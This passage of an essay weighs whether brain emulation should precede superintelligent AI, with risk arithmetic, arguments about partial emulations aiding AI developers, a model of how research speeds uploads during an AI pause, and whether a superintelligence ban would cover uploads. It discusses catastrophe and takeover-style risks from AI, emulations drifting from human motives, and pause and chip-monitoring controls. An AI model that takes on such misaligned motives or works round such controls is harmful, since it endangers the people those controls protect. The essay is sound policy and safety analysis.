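As a hypothetical example, suppose that going straight to synthetic AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it cuts the risk of the later AI transition below about 22%, because 0.9 × 0.78 is roughly 0.7, the chance of avoiding catastrophe by going straight to AI. If the arrival of emulations also carried a 30% risk, developing them first would be no safer even if the later transition carried no risk.

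Emulations might reduce the second risk. They could work on alignment around the clock, and minds running on computers might follow a fast-improving AI more easily than biological humans could. But this advantage would be modest at five times human speed, and the emulations might also build synthetic AI sooner. If competition among copies had put less cautious minds in charge by then, the second transition could be more dangerous than the one humanity had hoped to avoid.

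Bostrom also warns that scientists working on emulation might first learn enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Such an AI might have a brain's abilities but lack a human's motives.

### How half an emulation could help AI developers

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends this warning into an argument against the research itself. Its author thinks a true emulation of a human would be very helpful and worth the risk, but objects to everything researchers would make before achieving one.

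The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain has many parts and processes, and some are much harder to measure and model than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to copy some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can copy a whole person.
3. AI developers can take such a partial emulation, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes.
4. They don't need the parts that make someone kind or sane, so they can finish first.

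A careful project might emulate a mouse before a human. The mouse would be no threat, but a competitor could multiply its emulated cortex many times over and train the result as an AI. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that only solving nearly all of it would be good.

Researchers might try to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole behaves well. The author thinks this would make matters worse, because it is easier to find a part that works than the part a human has. The result might be just like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else. Leaving out the brain's ability to learn would be safer, but an uploaded person who lasted only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

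Secrecy would not work either, according to the author, because a project this large would need too many people and tools for its discoveries to stay secret. A team also could not copy a brain without understanding any of it, because every practical plan relies on models of its smaller parts.

The history of AI gives the argument little support, since most of the major advances behind current AI came from mathematics and engineering, with little help from neuroscience. The author accepts this but replies that neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer AI useful ideas. Some investors apparently think it could. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

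Byrnes agrees that projects aimed at a complete human emulation are probably harmful, but he still thinks mapping the brain's connections is worthwhile, as he argued in 2023. He thinks different parts of the brain hold different kinds of information. He believes the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, which is what AI developers would want. Thousands of studies have already examined small pieces of cortex, so he thinks a map of the whole brain would add little to what developers can learn.

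Our innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, come from what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, which consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first. Developers can build powerful AI without knowing how compassion works, but people trying to give an AI good motives might need to know.

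Byrnes also doubts that anyone could profit from a brain model they did not understand. He notes that the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* quickly enough to play it, whereas someone who understands the game's logic can run it on almost any computer.

The essay accepts this argument only in part, because a published connectome might still help somebody finish a partial emulation, and research that avoids the core of how intelligence works may be safe only because it is of little use for alignment. Much of the disagreement is about priorities. The essay's priority is to delay AI for as long as possible, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it for very long and will accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for progress on alignment. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040 or 2050, so even his limited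 project could come too late.

Another commenter replies that AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from brains. The commenter argues that emulation research makes little difference unless governments ban AI, in which case it is the safest thing to fund. The author answers that an upload could protect us from AI only if it could do something AI could not, and that shortly before the upload was finished, that ability would already be on a computer for someone else to take.

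This is a strong reply, but it matters less as AI improves. If the best AI already matches the brain's methods, a half-finished emulation gives developers nothing new. A finished upload would also have no special ability to protect us, and would be valuable only because of whose mind it was.

### How much would faster brain research help?

Even people who want emulation first mostly accept that it would need a pause in AI. A simple calculation shows how much money spent on emulation now might improve the odds. Suppose emulation takes *T* months from the start of a pause, and that the pause has the same risk *h* of ending in every month. The chance that it lasts long enough is

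e^(−*h* × *T*)

If earlier research brings emulation forward by Δ months, the chance rises by about

*h* × Δ × e^(−*h* × *T*)

This gain is small if the pause is very stable, because emulation would arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, because the pause would collapse first. The gain is largest when *h* is 1/*T*, meaning that the pause lasts on average as long as emulation takes. The gain is then Δ/(e × *T*), where e is about 2.718.

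Suppose that emulation takes 12 months and that $100 million of research brings it forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days.

| Monthly risk that the pause ends | Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 months | 89% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 8.3% | 12 months | 37% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 3.3 months | 3% | 0.3 |

So the research would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point at best, and only if the world pauses and has a use for uploads. If the chance of both is 1%, the overall gain is less than one in 10,000.

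The nine-day figure is little more than a guess. The speed-up could be that small if human-level AI soon redid most of the funded work. But if a much larger programme brought emulation forward by six months, the best-case gain would be 25 percentage points. The formula depends only on the ratio of Δ to *T*, so anyone who thinks money could remove a large fraction of the wait should be much more optimistic.

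The 12-month figure is also doubtful, because it depends on human-level AI doing much of the research during the pause. A stricter halt would forbid such AI and leave the work to people, who might need 20 years. If funding then saved two of those years, the best-case gain would be about four percentage points, but the pause would have to last for decades. Uploads that woke up the day before the pause ended could do very little, so *T* should also include the time they need for their own work.

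The calculation assumes a constant risk, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely in practice. Hidden projects and cheaper chips could make a pause more fragile each year, while effective inspections could make it stronger. The calculation also leaves out the harm that emulation research could do to the pause if other countries saw it as a secret way of building AI.

### The pauses on offer

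The longest detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and large numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts work on alignment during the pause. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if this work failed.

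| Route | Time needed | Would ten years be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| First human emulation, with human-level AI doing much of the research | A year or more | Probably |
| First human emulation without such AI | 20 years or more | Probably not |
| Researchers born from selected embryos | 20 to 25 years | No |
| An implant that makes healthy adults much smarter | Unknown | Unknown |

A ten-year pause could therefore allow emulation, but mainly because people would keep using the kind of AI that emulation was meant to precede. If they trusted those AIs to design the upload, they would need a reason not to trust them with alignment directly. One possible reason is that checking an emulation against the original person's behaviour might be easier than checking a theory of alignment.

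Companies' actual pauses have been far shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind its rivals.

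Even if each such delay gained three days and companies repeated it every six weeks, they would gain about 26 days a year and need roughly 14 years to gain one year for emulation. Anthropic did not intend its delay to make room for merging, but voluntary delays of this size by one company fall far short of what the merger position needs.

### Would a ban on superintelligence cover uploads?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has since said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

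A ban on AI systems would not naturally apply to a person with selected genes, however intelligent they became. A simple implant that reads brain signals should also be allowed. But an implant that did most of its owner's thinking might itself count as a banned system, even though its owner would not. Surgeons could then implant only devices much less capable than merging with AI requires.

Uploads are harder to classify because an upload began as a human but is also a program that runs on AI chips. If the law counts uploads as artificial, the broad ban would outlaw any that became superhuman, and the narrow ban might outlaw any that rewrote themselves to become smarter. Rules on chips could apply to uploads even sooner, since a group that needed 20,000 chips could hardly avoid the monitoring that MIRI proposes.

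Lawmakers could exempt uploads, but would then have to decide how much an upload may change and still count as one. Without a limit, a company could scan a volunteer, replace almost everything in the resulting mind and claim that the superintelligence it had built was legally a person. A strict limit could keep uploads human, but it would also prevent them from becoming artilects.
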